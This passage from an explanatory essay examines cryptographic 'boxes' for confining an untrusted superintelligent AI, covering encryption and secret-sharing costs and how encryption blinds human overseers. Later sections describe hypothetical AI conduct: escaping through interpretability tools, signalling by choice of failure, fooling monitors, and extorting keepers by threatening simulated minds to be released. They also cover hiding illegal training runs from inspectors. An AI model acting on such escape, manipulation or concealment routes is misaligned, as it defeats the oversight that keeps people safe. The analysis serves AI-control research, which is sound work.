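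The slowdowns for the first two measured systems are higher in this table than the earlier ones because the table assumes a fully occupied processor. A 128-token prompt is too short to keep an H100 fully occupied. The H100 that processed it in 0.03 seconds in plaintext ran at about 7 × 10¹³ operations a second, a seventh of the speed assumed here.

Writing is slower than reading because the host works on one token at a time. A host that ran a hundred copies of the AI at once could share much of the work between them, bringing the computing time per token closer to the figures for reading. This would help people who wanted many attempts at one proof, but it wouldn't make any single attempt faster. The figure based on Park and colleagues may also be too high for a large model, since the work of bootstrapping and softmax grows more slowly than the number of weights.

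Other factors would make a box slower than the table suggests. If the model were a mixture of experts with a trillion total weights, running every expert would multiply the table's times by about ten. Encrypting the weights would add more time, and 100 billion encrypted weights would fill at least 72 terabytes, the memory of 900 H100s. Even so, a group that badly wanted one 10,000-token answer might be willing to wait several months for it.

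For the foreseeable future, anyone who boxes a large AI will have to train it in plaintext first. A million of these processors would finish a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 12 days in plaintext. With a slowdown of 100,000, they would need about 3,200 years. The measured slowdowns of 23,000 and 59,000, which come from systems that don't even encrypt the weights, would still mean about 730 and 1,900 years.

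### Two forecasts

*FHE Can't Save Us*, a post published in August 2024 and revised since, argues that this overhead rules out cryptographic boxes. It puts the slowdown at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000, and most of the measured values fall within that range. It also says that encryption increases the amount of data by a factor of 100 to 1,000, a range that includes the 360 calculated above.

The post's formula for the running time is wrong, however. The post estimates that the time is roughly proportional to λ⁴ × 2ᴸ, where λ is the security parameter and L is the number of operations that must happen one after another. Each extra sequential operation would then double the time. With λ = 128 and only 100 such operations, the result is already about 3 × 10³⁸, so if the formula were right, no computer could ever run a language model under encryption.

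The measurements show no such growth. Under the formula, even a model's second layer would take astronomically longer than its first. One layer of Llama-3-8B took 10.6 seconds on an H100 when You and colleagues ran it with Jayashankar and colleagues' software. If time grows in proportion to depth, the model's 32 layers should take about 340 seconds. Jayashankar and colleagues measured 370 seconds for the whole run.

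Exponential growth occurs in the simplest schemes if nothing reduces the noise. Bootstrapping prevents this growth, although the author attributes much of it to bootstrapping in the notes behind the post. If the host can do ten multiplications in a row before it must bootstrap, a computation 1,000 levels deep needs 100 rounds of bootstrapping, and one 2,000 levels deep needs 200.

The post also says that multiplying two encrypted 32-bit whole numbers takes 9 seconds. That is a poor guide to how fast encrypted AI would run, because neural networks don't need such exact arithmetic. When multiplying the encrypted tables described earlier, a B200 did about 2 million multiplications in 40.8 milliseconds, or one about every 20 billionths of a second, though with less precision.

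Despite these errors, the post is right about its main example, encrypting the whole process of training and testing an advanced AI. Under the revised version's very optimistic assumptions, dedicated chips could reduce the slowdown to a factor of 10 to 100, but developers would still need 10 to 100 times their normal computing budget. The argument is much weaker against encrypting a finished model to answer one important question.

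Christiano was more hopeful in 2010. He guessed that homomorphic encryption then made a computation billions of times slower, but that the factor might eventually fall to about 100. The field has since made more than half of the tenfold improvements needed to get there. *FHE Cheddar Tutorial* (2026), a set of slides from Seoul National University, shows bootstrapping getting 7.9 times faster each year in an early period and 1.8 times more recently.

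At an improvement of 1.8 times a year, cutting a 10,000-fold slowdown to 100-fold would take about eight years. It could take longer, because some of the gains come from faster GPUs, which also speed up plaintext AI. It could also happen sooner with better software, as the 24.5-fold improvement to THOR's program suggests. With a 100-fold slowdown, the model in the estimate would write its 10,000 tokens in under seven minutes, but the training run would still occupy a million processors for more than three years.

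## Secret sharing, quantum schemes and secure hardware

Homomorphic encryption is slow, and its secrecy depends on a mathematical problem that someone may solve. In 2023, Lysandre Terrisse, a student who writes on LessWrong, began looking for a cryptographic box with neither weakness. He wanted perfect secrecy, which would also protect the AI from an operator who keeps a copy and waits for better attacks. He first tried a quantum scheme. In July 2026 he turned to secure multi-party computation (MPC), a technique from the 1980s that splits a computation among several machines. Chip makers sell processors that hide a program from the computer's owner, which are much faster but serve a different purpose.

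### A quantum one-time pad

The one-time pad, the cipher that the wartime teleprinters used, encrypts a bit by flipping it if a coin toss lands heads. The ciphertext is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the message was. A quantum computer works on qubits, which can be 0, 1 or a combination of both. The quantum version of the pad needs two coin tosses per qubit. One decides whether to swap 0 and 1, and the other decides whether to reverse the sign of the part that stands for 1. To anyone who doesn't know the results of the tosses, the encrypted qubit looks completely random.

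In December 2023, Terrisse planned to build a box on the scheme in Liang's *Symmetric quantum fully homomorphic encryption with perfect security* (2013). The host replaces each operation, or gate, with a version adjusted to the key, so the result stays encrypted under the same key. Each gate becomes at most three gates, so the encrypted program is at most about three times as long. Liang proved that the ciphertext looks completely random before and after a computation.

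The scheme has an obvious drawback for a box, because the host needs the secret key to adjust the gates and can use that key to decrypt everything. Liang acknowledged that only the key's owner could process the data correctly.

Terrisse's *Disproving and partially fixing a fully homomorphic encryption scheme with perfect secrecy* (2024) then found that the scheme leaks information even to someone without the key. The flaw appears in the controlled-NOT, a gate that flips a target bit only if a control bit is 1. Suppose the key flips both bits.

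| Control and target | Ciphertext before | After the gate | Ciphertext after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Liang proved that each ciphertext looks random by itself, but an observer can learn the control bit by comparing two of them. The bit was 1 if the ciphertext changed and 0 if it stayed the same.

The fault affects whole programs too, because the ciphertext repeats whenever the plaintext does. If a program returns to its starting state after two steps on one input and after three on another, the host can tell the inputs apart by counting the steps before the ciphertext repeats. It could also tell a busy AI from a harmless program that sits idle, so the scheme fails the guessing game.

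To prevent this, the key has to change as the computation proceeds. Terrisse gave the key to one person and the ciphertext to another, and asked what they could compute if each updated their own part without talking to the other. XOR works, because the XOR of two ciphertexts is an encryption of the XOR of the messages, under the XOR of the keys. His program then tried every function of two bits and found that only those that can be built from XOR work. Qubits allow somewhat more, since Terrisse found safe updates for all the Clifford gates, which include the controlled-NOT. But some computations also need a gate outside this family, usually one called T, and his search found no safe update for T that didn't use extra qubits.

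Gupte and Vaikuntanathan (2024), in *How to Construct Quantum FHE, Generically*, explain why the T gate is difficult. Applying it to an encrypted qubit leaves an error only if a certain key bit is 1. The host can't see that bit, so it doesn't know whether to make a correction. Working schemes solve this by also giving the host the key bits under ordinary homomorphic encryption. Urmila Mahadev's scheme, the first to let a customer without a quantum computer use the host's in this way, relies on learning with errors, the assumption Terrisse wanted to avoid.

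### How far perfect secrecy can go

*Limitations on information theoretically secure quantum homomorphic encryption* (Yu, Pérez-Delgado and Fitzsimons, 2014) had already ruled out an efficient scheme of the most general kind. It considers a host that can carry out any computation from a set S. If the ciphertext reveals nothing to the host about the data, then in effect the data never left the customer, and the host's reply can only be an instruction for transforming it. The reply must therefore identify the computation, which takes at least log₂|S| qubits, where |S| is the number of computations in the set.

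That number grows extremely fast. There are (2ⁿ)! reversible functions on n bits, since each one rearranges the 2ⁿ possible inputs. For three bits, that is 8! = 40,320 functions, and the reply needs 16 qubits. For ten bits, the reply needs about 8,770 qubits, and for twenty bits, more than 19 million.

Newman (2018) showed in *Further Limitations on Information-Theoretically Secure Quantum Homomorphic Encryption* that the exponential growth remains even if a scheme leaks a little information. He also notes that cryptographers already knew homomorphic encryption with perfect secrecy was impossible on ordinary computers. *Privacy and correctness trade-offs for information-theoretically secure quantum homomorphic encryption* (2022) derives further limits for schemes that also hide the host's circuit from the customer, which a box doesn't need to do because its interpreter is public.

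These bounds apply to schemes that can evaluate every function. Newman points out that they don't rule out a scheme for circuits up to a chosen size, because there are far fewer such circuits than functions. That might matter for a box, which only has to run one public interpreter for a preset number of steps. However, the quantum schemes he surveys that avoid computational assumptions are far too limited for an AI. One of them handles Clifford circuits with a constant number of T gates.

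In *Quantum fully homomorphic encryption scheme based on universal quantum circuit* (2014), Liang then claimed perfect secrecy for another scheme, in which the host doesn't need the encryption key. But five months later, Liang and Yang accepted in *Quantum fully homomorphic encryption scheme based on quantum fault-tolerant construction* (2015) that a fully homomorphic quantum scheme with perfect secrecy would need exponential storage. Terrisse had hoped to try a second scheme of Liang's, but his 2026 proposal needs no quantum computer.

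### Sharing, adding and multiplying among three machines

In the 1980s, Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Avi Wigderson, and independently David Chaum, Claude Crépeau and Ivan Damgård, discovered how to compute any function on split data with perfect secrecy. In Terrisse's version of a box, the owner splits the AI's code into three sets of shares and sends each set to a different machine. The machines run a public interpreter on their shares and return shares of the answer. Each machine sees only random numbers, so nobody needs a secret key.

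The shares come from Shamir's method, as in the 3-of-5 key, but with a straight line instead of a parabola. Any two machines can therefore recover a secret, while one machine's share reveals nothing about it. Suppose the secrets are 4 and 2, and all arithmetic wraps around at 17. The owner picks random slopes, say 3 and 6, and gives machine number z the values 4 + 3z and 2 + 6z.

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 | Hidden value |
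|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 4 |
| Shares of 2 | 8 | 14 | 3 | 2 |
| Sums | 15 | 7 | 16 | 6 |
| Products | 5 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Mask on a parabola | 6 | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| Masked products | 11 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Same mask on a line | 15 | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| New shares of the product | 5 | 2 | 16 | 8 |

To add the secrets, each machine adds its own two shares. The sum of two lines is a line, and its height at zero is the sum of the secrets. Machines 1 and 2 could reveal that sum by doubling machine 1's total and subtracting machine 2's, which gives 2 × 15 − 7 = 23, or 6 on this clock. They don't have to exchange anything until they choose to reveal it.

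Multiplying is harder, because the product of two lines is a parabola. Machine 1 multiplies 7 by 8 and gets 56, which is 5 on the clock. The other two do the same with their shares and get 4 and 5. The parabola's height at zero is the answer, and finding it takes all three points. It equals three times the first result, minus three times the second, plus the third, or 15 − 12 + 5 = 8. Multiplying two such parabolas would give a curve that takes five points to determine, and there are only three machines, so the machines have to replace the parabola with a line before the next multiplication.

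They do this with a mask, a random number that none of them knows. Each machine picks a random number and deals out shares of it twice, once on a parabola and once on a line. Each machine then adds up its parabola shares and, separately, its line shares. The totals are shares of the mask, which is the sum of the three random numbers, here 12. Each machine adds its parabola share of the mask to its share of the product and announces the result. The announced results are 11, 1 and 7, from which everyone can work out that the masked product is 3. This reveals nothing about the product itself because the mask is random. Finally, each machine subtracts its line share of the mask from 3. The new shares, 5, 2 and 16, are on a line whose height at zero is the product, 8.

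Additions and multiplications are enough to compute any circuit. To work with bits, Terrisse used a number system with four elements, in which adding 0s and 1s is XOR and multiplying them is AND. The number system needs at least four elements because each machine must have its own point on the line and the secret is at zero.

The machines can prepare the masks in advance, since masks don't depend on the data. They can also multiply many pairs of numbers at once, so each layer of multiplications needs only one exchange of messages. With more machines, they could do several layers before reducing the curve's degree.

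### Why two machines are not enough

Two machines can't find the height of a parabola from two points, and no cleverer method gets around the problem. Suppose one machine has a bit x, the other has a bit y, and they want to learn x AND y and nothing more. Each bases its messages on its own bit, its own random numbers and the conversation so far. The probability of a whole conversation t is therefore a product,

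A(t, x) · B(t, y).

If y is 0, the answer is 0 whatever x is, so the conversation must not reveal x. That means A(t, 0) = A(t, 1) for every conversation t that can then occur. If x is 0, the same reasoning gives B(t, 0) = B(t, 1). Therefore A(t, 1) · B(t, 1) equals A(t, 0) · B(t, 0), so every conversation is as likely when both bits are 1 as when both are 0, and the machines can't get the answer from the conversation. This argument doesn't apply to XOR, because a machine that learns the XOR can work out the other's bit anyway.

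Two machines are enough if someone gives them suitable random numbers beforehand. In a box, the owner could do so. For each multiplication, the owner picks random numbers a and b, computes c = ab, and splits all three between the machines. To multiply x by y, the machines announce d = x − a and e = y − b, then compute shares of

xy = c + d·b + e·a + d·e.

If x = 4, y = 2, a = 9 and b = 5, then c = 45, d = −5 and e = −3, and the formula gives 45 − 25 − 27 + 15 = 8. Cryptographers call a, b and c a Beaver triple. Each triple is safe for only one multiplication, so the owner has to do at least one multiplication for every multiplication the AI does. Owners with that much computing power may not need a host for its speed, though they may still want one for safety.

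### Terrisse's demonstration

Terrisse tested his version with cellular automata, grids of cells that update by a fixed rule. On a row of 256 cells, Rule 60, which needs only XOR, ran at about 133,000 steps a second. Rule 110, which also needs AND and can in principle carry out any computation, ran at about 4,000. In the Game of Life, which can also carry out any computation, a large pattern called Breeder 1 took about a second per step, three times as long as without protection. He argues that protection slows a computation by only a constant factor, because each gate becomes a fixed number of operations.

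The demonstration kept all three sets of shares in separate lists inside one program on one computer. It shows that the arithmetic works, but anyone who could read that computer's memory could have read the secrets. It also left out the time messages take to travel.

That time would largely determine the speed of Rule 110. *LRD-MPC* (2026), which tests a way to speed up MPC, assumes a delay of 35 milliseconds, the average between northern and southern cities in the United States. Each step of Rule 110 needs two multiplications in a row. At 35 milliseconds per exchange, the machines could run about 14 steps a second instead of 4,000.

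Shorter distances would reduce the delay. Terrisse recommends placing the machines at least a kilometre apart to make signalling between them harder, and light covers a kilometre in 3.3 microseconds. But in *Beyond Latency*, Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026) doubt that machines in one place, perhaps under one provider, can be trusted not to collude. They treat a long-distance network with a 70-millisecond round trip as the normal case.

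### Language models under MPC

Published times for language models don't show MPC running orders of magnitude faster than homomorphic encryption, as Terrisse says it does. In *PUMA* (2023), Dong, Lu and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, at about five minutes per token with both the weights and the prompt hidden. The survey *From Models to Services* (2026) still uses that figure and adds that most tests stop at models the size of BERT. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites about eight minutes per token on ordinary processors for BumbleBee, a two-machine system. Using homomorphic encryption, You and colleagues processed a whole 128-token prompt for the slightly larger Llama-3-8B in 94.5 seconds on one H100, though the weights were readable and the hardware was newer.

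Two-machine systems on GPUs are much faster. Most of them use function secret sharing, in which a dealer prepares a one-time key for each comparison or table lookup so that the machines need few exchanges. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites 18.8 seconds for BERT-Base over a local network. Homomorphic encryption took 15.0 seconds on an H100 in You and colleagues' tests.

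The keys account for much of the overhead. One BERT-Base run uses 17.1 gigabytes of them, and one LLaMA2-7B query uses 256 gigabytes. Sending 256 gigabytes over the 5-gigabit-per-second connection in *LRD-MPC* would take nearly seven minutes. A dealer can send the keys in advance, which shortens the wait for an answer but doesn't reduce the total work. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) reduced the size of the keys by 20–24% and ran BERT and GPT-style models 1.24 to 1.5 times faster than the previous best system of this kind. Its setting normally leaves the model's weights public, which a cryptographic box can't allow.

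These fast systems also give up the perfect secrecy that attracted Terrisse to MPC. They expand short random seeds into long keys with ciphers such as AES, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could break them. They rely on the assumption that AES is secure, which is simpler and better tested than the assumptions behind homomorphic encryption.

Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same GPUs, over emulated networks. They found function secret sharing gives the quickest answers if bandwidth and storage are plentiful. They expect future hardware to favour homomorphic encryption, because computing usually improves faster than communication.

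### What the machines' operators must not do

In Terrisse's proposal, perfect secrecy holds only while no two of the three machines pool their shares. If two operators do, they can recover the AI's code with a subtraction, as can a hacker who copies data from two machines. Under homomorphic encryption, any number of hosts could pool their ciphertexts without learning anything, as long as the cipher remained unbroken and the secret key stayed secret.

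Adding machines makes collusion harder. To keep the data secret from any t machines, the owner hides it in a curve that takes t + 1 points to determine and gives each machine one point. Multiplying two such curves produces one that takes 2t + 1 points, so the owner needs 2t + 1 machines. For example, seven machines can withstand collusion by three of them. Adding machines also increases the work. In *Federated Inference* (2026), going from two machines to five raised the time to run small neural networks from under a second to several seconds, even without a network between the machines.

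The argument that an encrypted AI has no detectable effect changes too. A single machine's shares contain no information about the AI's code, so the code can't change that machine's behaviour in a way that would reveal anything about it, even to an observer with unlimited computing power. But this applies only to one machine at a time, and the shares on all three machines together determine everything the AI does. The argument therefore doesn't rule out an effect that depends on two machines jointly, such as a pattern in their combined radio emissions. Terrisse's distances and shielding are meant to make such effects small.

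The wires between the machines also need protection. The machines broadcast masked products openly but send the shares of each mask privately, and an eavesdropper who collected enough shares could remove the mask. If ordinary encryption protected the wires, secrecy would again depend on the eavesdropper's limited computing power. Perfect secrecy would require one-time pads as long as all the private messages combined, or wires that nobody can tap.

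The simple protocol also assumes each machine follows the instructions. In the multiplication above, suppose machine 3 announces 8 instead of 7. The others compute 3 × 11 − 3 × 1 + 8 = 38, which is 4 on the clock instead of 3. The new shares then hide 9 instead of 8, and nobody notices, because any three points fit some parabola. A dishonest operator could use errors like this to make the arbiter pass an answer it should reject.

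Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson gave a version that withstands such cheating if more than two-thirds of the machines are honest, so tolerating even one cheating machine requires at least four machines in total. Other designs attach a secret checksum to each share. Using a model of the hardware, Xue and colleagues estimate that protection against cheating makes their own design 2.5 to 3.5 times slower over a local network.

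The machines can run the arbiter on their shares and send the owner the shares of its verdict, then the shares of the answer only if the arbiter approves it. Once the owner combines the answer's shares, the answer is plaintext and can influence people like any decrypted answer. Any two machines could also combine their shares of a rejected answer, so any two operators together have the same power as the holder of the secret key under homomorphic encryption.

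### Secure hardware

Confidential computing hides a program from the computer's owner with a tiny fraction of this overhead. The processor sets aside a protected area for the program, keeps its memory encrypted, and blocks access by the operating system and other software. Inside the chip, the program runs on plaintext at nearly full speed. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4–8% loss in language model throughput on Nvidia's H100, and the loss shrank as the workload grew. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* cites overheads of less than 7%.

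A customer checks such a machine from a distance through a process called remote attestation. The details vary, but it usually works like this:

1. The chip contains a secret signing key, and its maker vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the protected area starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the code and settings loaded into it.
3. The customer sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the fingerprint. The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old answer.
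4. The customer checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with the expected one, and only then sends secret data through an encrypted channel.

In *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), for example, a customer checks a protected virtual machine in this way before sending it a prompt, and the cloud company never sees the prompt in plaintext. Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether it is safe. Xue and colleagues add that attestation doesn't prove an unprotected GPU next to the protected area computed the right result.

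The customer also has to trust that nobody has tampered with the chip. In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that use inexpensive devices placed between a processor and its memory. The host's operator has the physical access these attacks need. The processors the researchers attacked always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. An attacker can therefore recognise repeated values, so the encryption fails the guessing game. With WireTap and TEE.fail, the researchers extracted attestation keys from the chips. Someone with such a key can convince a customer that a program is running in secure hardware when it is running on an ordinary computer.

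Even perfect hardware of this kind would do little to confine an AI, because it only protects the program from its host. The processor works on plaintext and follows the AI's own branches, so the AI can vary its timing, its memory use and the chip's power consumption, which are the kinds of channel that worried Lampson. The AI can also use any network access the protected program has, and the operators can't see what it is doing.

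Secure hardware can still help enforce rules that people set from outside. Attestation could show that a particular arbiter checks everything the AI sends out, or that each machine in an MPC box runs the agreed protocol. *TAMI-MPC* (2026) and Xue and colleagues combine MPC with trusted hardware mainly to make it faster, but the same combination would force operators to break their chips before they could pool their shares. Chips from different makers would be the best choice, since one attack that worked on all of them would expose every share.

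## What encryption hides from the people in charge

Developers who test an untrusted AI on an ordinary isolated computer can read its written reasoning, examine the numbers inside its network, see which files it opens and stop it when something looks wrong. They can do none of this with a cryptographic box, because the host sees only ciphertext and the key holder must not decrypt the AI's memory.

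### A run that nobody can watch

In the comments on *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano told a reader that someone watching the encrypted run can't even tell whether the AI "just gave up". Suppose a run takes 46 days, as in the slowest of the assumed cases above, and the AI starts repeating itself on the second day. Anyone who could read its output in plaintext would stop the run within minutes, but the host carries on for another 44 days, and then the arbiter rejects the answer. The makers don't learn whether to change the question, the encryption settings or the AI.

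The operators can switch the machine off whenever they like, but they can't base that decision on the AI's behavior because they can't see it. A commenter on *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* asked how anyone would know whether a box had worked if it released nothing, and why anyone would run an AI they couldn't see. Terrisse answered that people would soon notice a leak, because the superintelligence would change the world dramatically and probably make Earth uninhabitable. That warning would come too late to be useful. He also said that running a superintelligence is never useful, and that he wanted the box for cases where somebody runs one anyway.

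Terrisse worried that a box might persuade people that a superintelligence was safe when it wasn't. He guessed there was about a 95% chance that superintelligences could find a flaw in a box even if thousands of cryptographers had approved it. The less certain people are about the encryption, the more they need to watch for signs that it has failed, which the box prevents them from doing.

### A monitor run under encryption

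Some of the supervision can move inside the box. The host can evaluate a second program, a monitor, on the AI's encrypted internal numbers, just as it evaluates the arbiter on the encrypted answer. A simple monitor, called a linear probe, multiplies each of these numbers by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Let g be 1 if the monitor raises an alarm at the current step and 0 if it doesn't. The circuit also keeps an encrypted flag, f, which starts at 0 and which it updates at every step:

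new f = f + g − f·g.

The flag f changes to 1 at the first alarm and stays there. After each update, the host multiplies everything in the AI's memory by 1 − f, which changes nothing while f is 0 but replaces the memory with zeros after an alarm. The circuit also multiplies the answer by 1 − f, so if there has been an alarm, the arbiter rejects the answer. The host performs the same operations in either case and never learns that the AI has been erased. Nobody decrypts anything during the run, so the AI can't signal by choosing when to stop.

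If the box gives the same verdict for an alarm and an ordinary failure, the monitor doesn't increase the number of bits that the AI can send. Overseers would probably like more detail, but the AI could then send a message by choosing how to fail. If only one answer is acceptable and the box reports which of eight reasons caused a failure, there are nine possible outcomes, and the limit rises from one bit to about 3.2.

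False alarms also do more harm when the monitor is encrypted. If it raises one for every 5,000 tokens on average, it will wipe out about 86% of harmless runs that are 10,000 tokens long. Without encryption, a person could read the flagged passages and dismiss most of them. With it, the only remedy is to raise the threshold for an alarm, which makes the monitor miss more real misbehaviour. The designers must also decide beforehand what misbehaviour looks like, and they need examples to test the monitor on. Those examples would have to come from weaker AIs unless the designers ran the dangerous AI in plaintext. An encrypted monitor can therefore replace a person who watches for known warning signs, but not one who investigates something unexpected.

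### Inspection as a channel

Operators could instead decrypt the AI's internal states and study them, but *Interpretability Tools Are an Attack Channel*, a LessWrong post of August 2022, argues that this gives a superintelligence a way out. Interpretability tools are programs for working out what a network is doing from its internal numbers. The post describes a hypothetical AI whose thoughts form a pattern that becomes malware when such a tool reads it. People have similarly made a DNA strand that infects the computer that sequences it. The post predicts that useful tools will be too complex for anyone to verify, so a clever enough AI would find a flaw in them.

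The amount of data supports this worry. Decrypting one layer's 4,096 numbers for one token of Llama-3-8B, at 16 bits each, reveals 65,536 bits. Decrypting all 32 layers reveals about 2.1 million. The AI can't set these numbers freely, so the most it could send is less than that, but nobody knows how much less.

The post adds that encrypting the training process wouldn't prevent a takeover inside the box. If training uses the tool's findings to adjust the AI's weights, an AI that controlled the tool could change its own weights. This danger applies to a complicated tool that runs as part of the encrypted program, but not to the linear probe, which only multiplies and adds. Hostile input can make a probe give the wrong result but can't make it do anything else.

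One commenter replied that programmers can make a narrow, well-defined interface with no security holes if they avoid languages such as C and some large pieces of software. Securing the interface is much easier than securing the AI. The commenter thought that the AI might still trick the people reading the results, and suggested removing those people from the process, for example by cutting the power automatically when a tool detects a particular plan. The post's author agreed that this was "pretty secure", but expected a superintelligence to make sure that the tool never detected the plan. The same objection applies to the flag described above.

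As a compromise, the author then suggested encrypting the training and decrypting only the tool's findings, on an isolated computer used for nothing else. The AI could then influence people only through those findings, but the author thought that would be enough for it to escape. People inspect an AI to decide whether to trust it, so it could show them whatever would persuade them to give it a wider channel, and then escape through that. Reliable tools could help it do this, since people have less reason to dismiss what an AI says if they can apparently check that the AI believes it.

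Other commenters doubted that the argument applies to the first AIs people will have to deal with. One expected AIs to become dangerous at a much lower level of intelligence, and pointed out that humans are nowhere near clever enough to take over a tool by thinking. Another proposed starting with an AI so handicapped that it barely functions, then removing the handicap in stages. If the AI's measured abilities fell below the trend from earlier stages, it might be hiding some of them. This test could suit a cryptographic box, because people would need to decrypt only a score at each stage.

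*The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* treats inspection as a trade-off. Inspection hurts the defenders when the tool reveals little relative to the data it lets through, the AI is highly capable, and the box has weak security. A cryptographic box improves security only until somebody decrypts the findings, so overseers would do best to release only the few most informative numbers. Christiano's arbiter is the extreme case, since it releases one bit about the answer and none about the reasoning.

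### Minds that nobody can see

Some objections concern the welfare of whatever is in the box. A reader of Christiano's post described how an AI might threaten people without speaking to them. If people believe that the AI would harm humanlike minds to achieve its goals, can create such minds inside the computer, and can predict that its keepers would care, they can work out the threat themselves. Switching off the machine would kill the minds, and the AI could torture them until somebody released it. The reader expected to immediately regret starting the run, and asked how quarantining the program was better than not running it at all.

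An AI that can't say anything may still be able to influence people through threats. In his reply to a similar objection, Christiano claimed only that his scheme doesn't make this kind of influence any worse.

The silent threat is a weak form of extortion. A threat normally works because the person making it will stop if the victim gives in. If the AI receives no new data during the run, it can't find out whether anyone has given in and can only act on a prediction of what its keepers will do. The keepers also can't find out whether it has hurt anyone. They can make giving in harder to predict, and harder to do, by fixing the length of the run in advance and splitting the key. Restricting what the AI knows also helps, because an AI that has seen only a factoring problem has little reason to think that its keepers care about humanlike minds.

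Even if the extortion fails, the moral problem remains, because an AI might create minds for its own purposes and those minds could suffer. The encryption that stops the AI from signalling also stops its keepers from looking for such minds. A monitor could search for signs of suffering, but its designers would have to know how to recognize suffering in a list of numbers. One reader suggested choosing sociopathic guardians, who wouldn't be moved by threats, but this wouldn't help any minds the AI created.

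The AI itself might also be conscious. Terrisse found it terrifying that anyone might be able to lock such an AI in a box. He accepted that an AI might not mind being unable to communicate, since it didn't evolve as animals did. But he expected a box to be useful to someone who wanted to hurt an AI. That person could feed it whatever they liked, and it couldn't answer. An ordinary computer with no screen would isolate an AI just as cruelly, but encryption would let the person responsible do this on a rented computer without its owner ever knowing.

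### Training on rented machines

The same secrecy could hide a dangerous AI from the authorities. In *Disproving and partially fixing a fully homomorphic encryption scheme with perfect secrecy*, Terrisse considered someone who wants to train a superintelligence illegally. At present they would need their own hidden computers, which are expensive and might be found. With an efficient homomorphic encryption scheme, they could rent far more computing power from a cloud company that couldn't see what they were doing.

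He concluded that the danger comes from low computational overhead rather than perfect secrecy, since authorities can't break the ordinary schemes either. Some specialised schemes might already be fast enough for certain neural networks. His own plan would have made them easier to use by encrypting any program automatically. He expected the authorities to catch most people who tried this before training began, because writing the software takes more people and more time. Still, he was unsure whether his research did more good than harm, and offered to stop if most people thought it harmful.

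Homomorphic encryption is far too slow for this today, since the large training run estimated earlier would take hundreds or thousands of years. With only the threefold slowdown that Terrisse measured for the Game of Life in *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, the same run would take about five weeks, and someone could rent the three sets of machines from three companies. Nobody has shown a slowdown close to that small for language models.

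The cloud company would also see more than Terrisse suggests, because encryption hides the data but not the circuit. The fast systems run a circuit built for one kind of neural network. A company running such a circuit would know the size of the network its customer was training and the number of training steps, but not what the network was learning. The customer could hide these details only by using a general interpreter, which is much slower. A rule requiring cloud companies to report large encrypted training runs could therefore detect training that uses the faster method.

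### Checking what data centres compute

Governments that agreed to limit AI training would need ways to check on one another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run. Inspectors could check the register by repeating some of the declared work in a data centre that all sides trust. According to the paper, this is difficult even without encryption, partly because a trusted data centre would be hard to establish.

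Encryption makes these checks less informative. If inspectors repeat an encrypted job and get the same ciphertexts, they can confirm that the host did the declared arithmetic, but not what it was for. Comparing a chip's memory with the declared job has the same weakness. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes taps on every wire into and out of a data centre. The taps compute hashes, short fingerprints that commit the operator to the data that passed through. An auditor can later demand the data behind any fingerprint and send it to a protected facility for checking. If the data is encrypted and only the customer has the key, the auditor will receive exactly what crossed the wire but won't be able to read it.

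Methods that measure how much a data centre computes are more reliable under encryption, because an encrypted computation uses more electricity than a plaintext one. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) uses power records to set an upper limit on hidden computation, without trying to identify the type of work. If 100,000 processors, each doing 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, ran encrypted jobs for a year, they would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations. If encryption slowed the work by a factor of 10,000, those operations could hide only about 1.6 × 10²³ operations of plaintext work, some 3,000 times too few for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶. At a slowdown of three, they could hide the entire run, so inspectors can tolerate encrypted computing only while the slowdown stays large.

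Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, try to identify training itself. A network in training repeats the same cycle of work, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Their method follows this rhythm as it drifts. On simulated data, it detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator wasn't hiding them, with a 1% false alarm rate. Operators could evade it only by drastically varying the amount of work in each cycle. This hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method caught at least 87% of such runs.

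An encrypted training run might be harder to recognise. The host would still repeat a fixed series of operations, which should produce a regular pattern. But a training cycle that takes ten seconds in plaintext would take more than a day if encryption slowed it by a factor of 10,000. Five minutes of measurements would then show only the shorter patterns of the encrypted arithmetic, which might look much the same whether the host was training a model or using one.

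*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists ways to find undeclared data centres, including inspections, suppliers' records and infrared satellite images. Encryption doesn't hide a building, its deliveries or its heat. But these methods don't help against someone who rents machines in a declared data centre.

Inspectors could forbid large encrypted jobs unless they had access to the key. A lawful box and an illegal training run can look identical from outside, so the rule would also apply to people using a box for its original purpose. To run a large AI in a box, they would have to give inspectors the power to open it.

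### Who decides what comes out

Whoever holds the key and runs the checks decides what leaves the box. They choose the questions and the arbiter's test, and only they see the verdict. A key holder could get a valuable answer and keep it for themselves while announcing that the run had failed. Outsiders can read the arbiter's code if the key holder publishes it, but they can't tell from the host's ciphertexts what anyone asked or what the AI replied. If the AI were powerful enough to need a box, this secret control would give a small group an enormous advantage over everyone else.

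People would also face strong pressure to relax the rules. Christiano doubted that a quarantine would last long if the AI inside were doing productive work for society. He thought people would almost certainly let it out before it had said anything.

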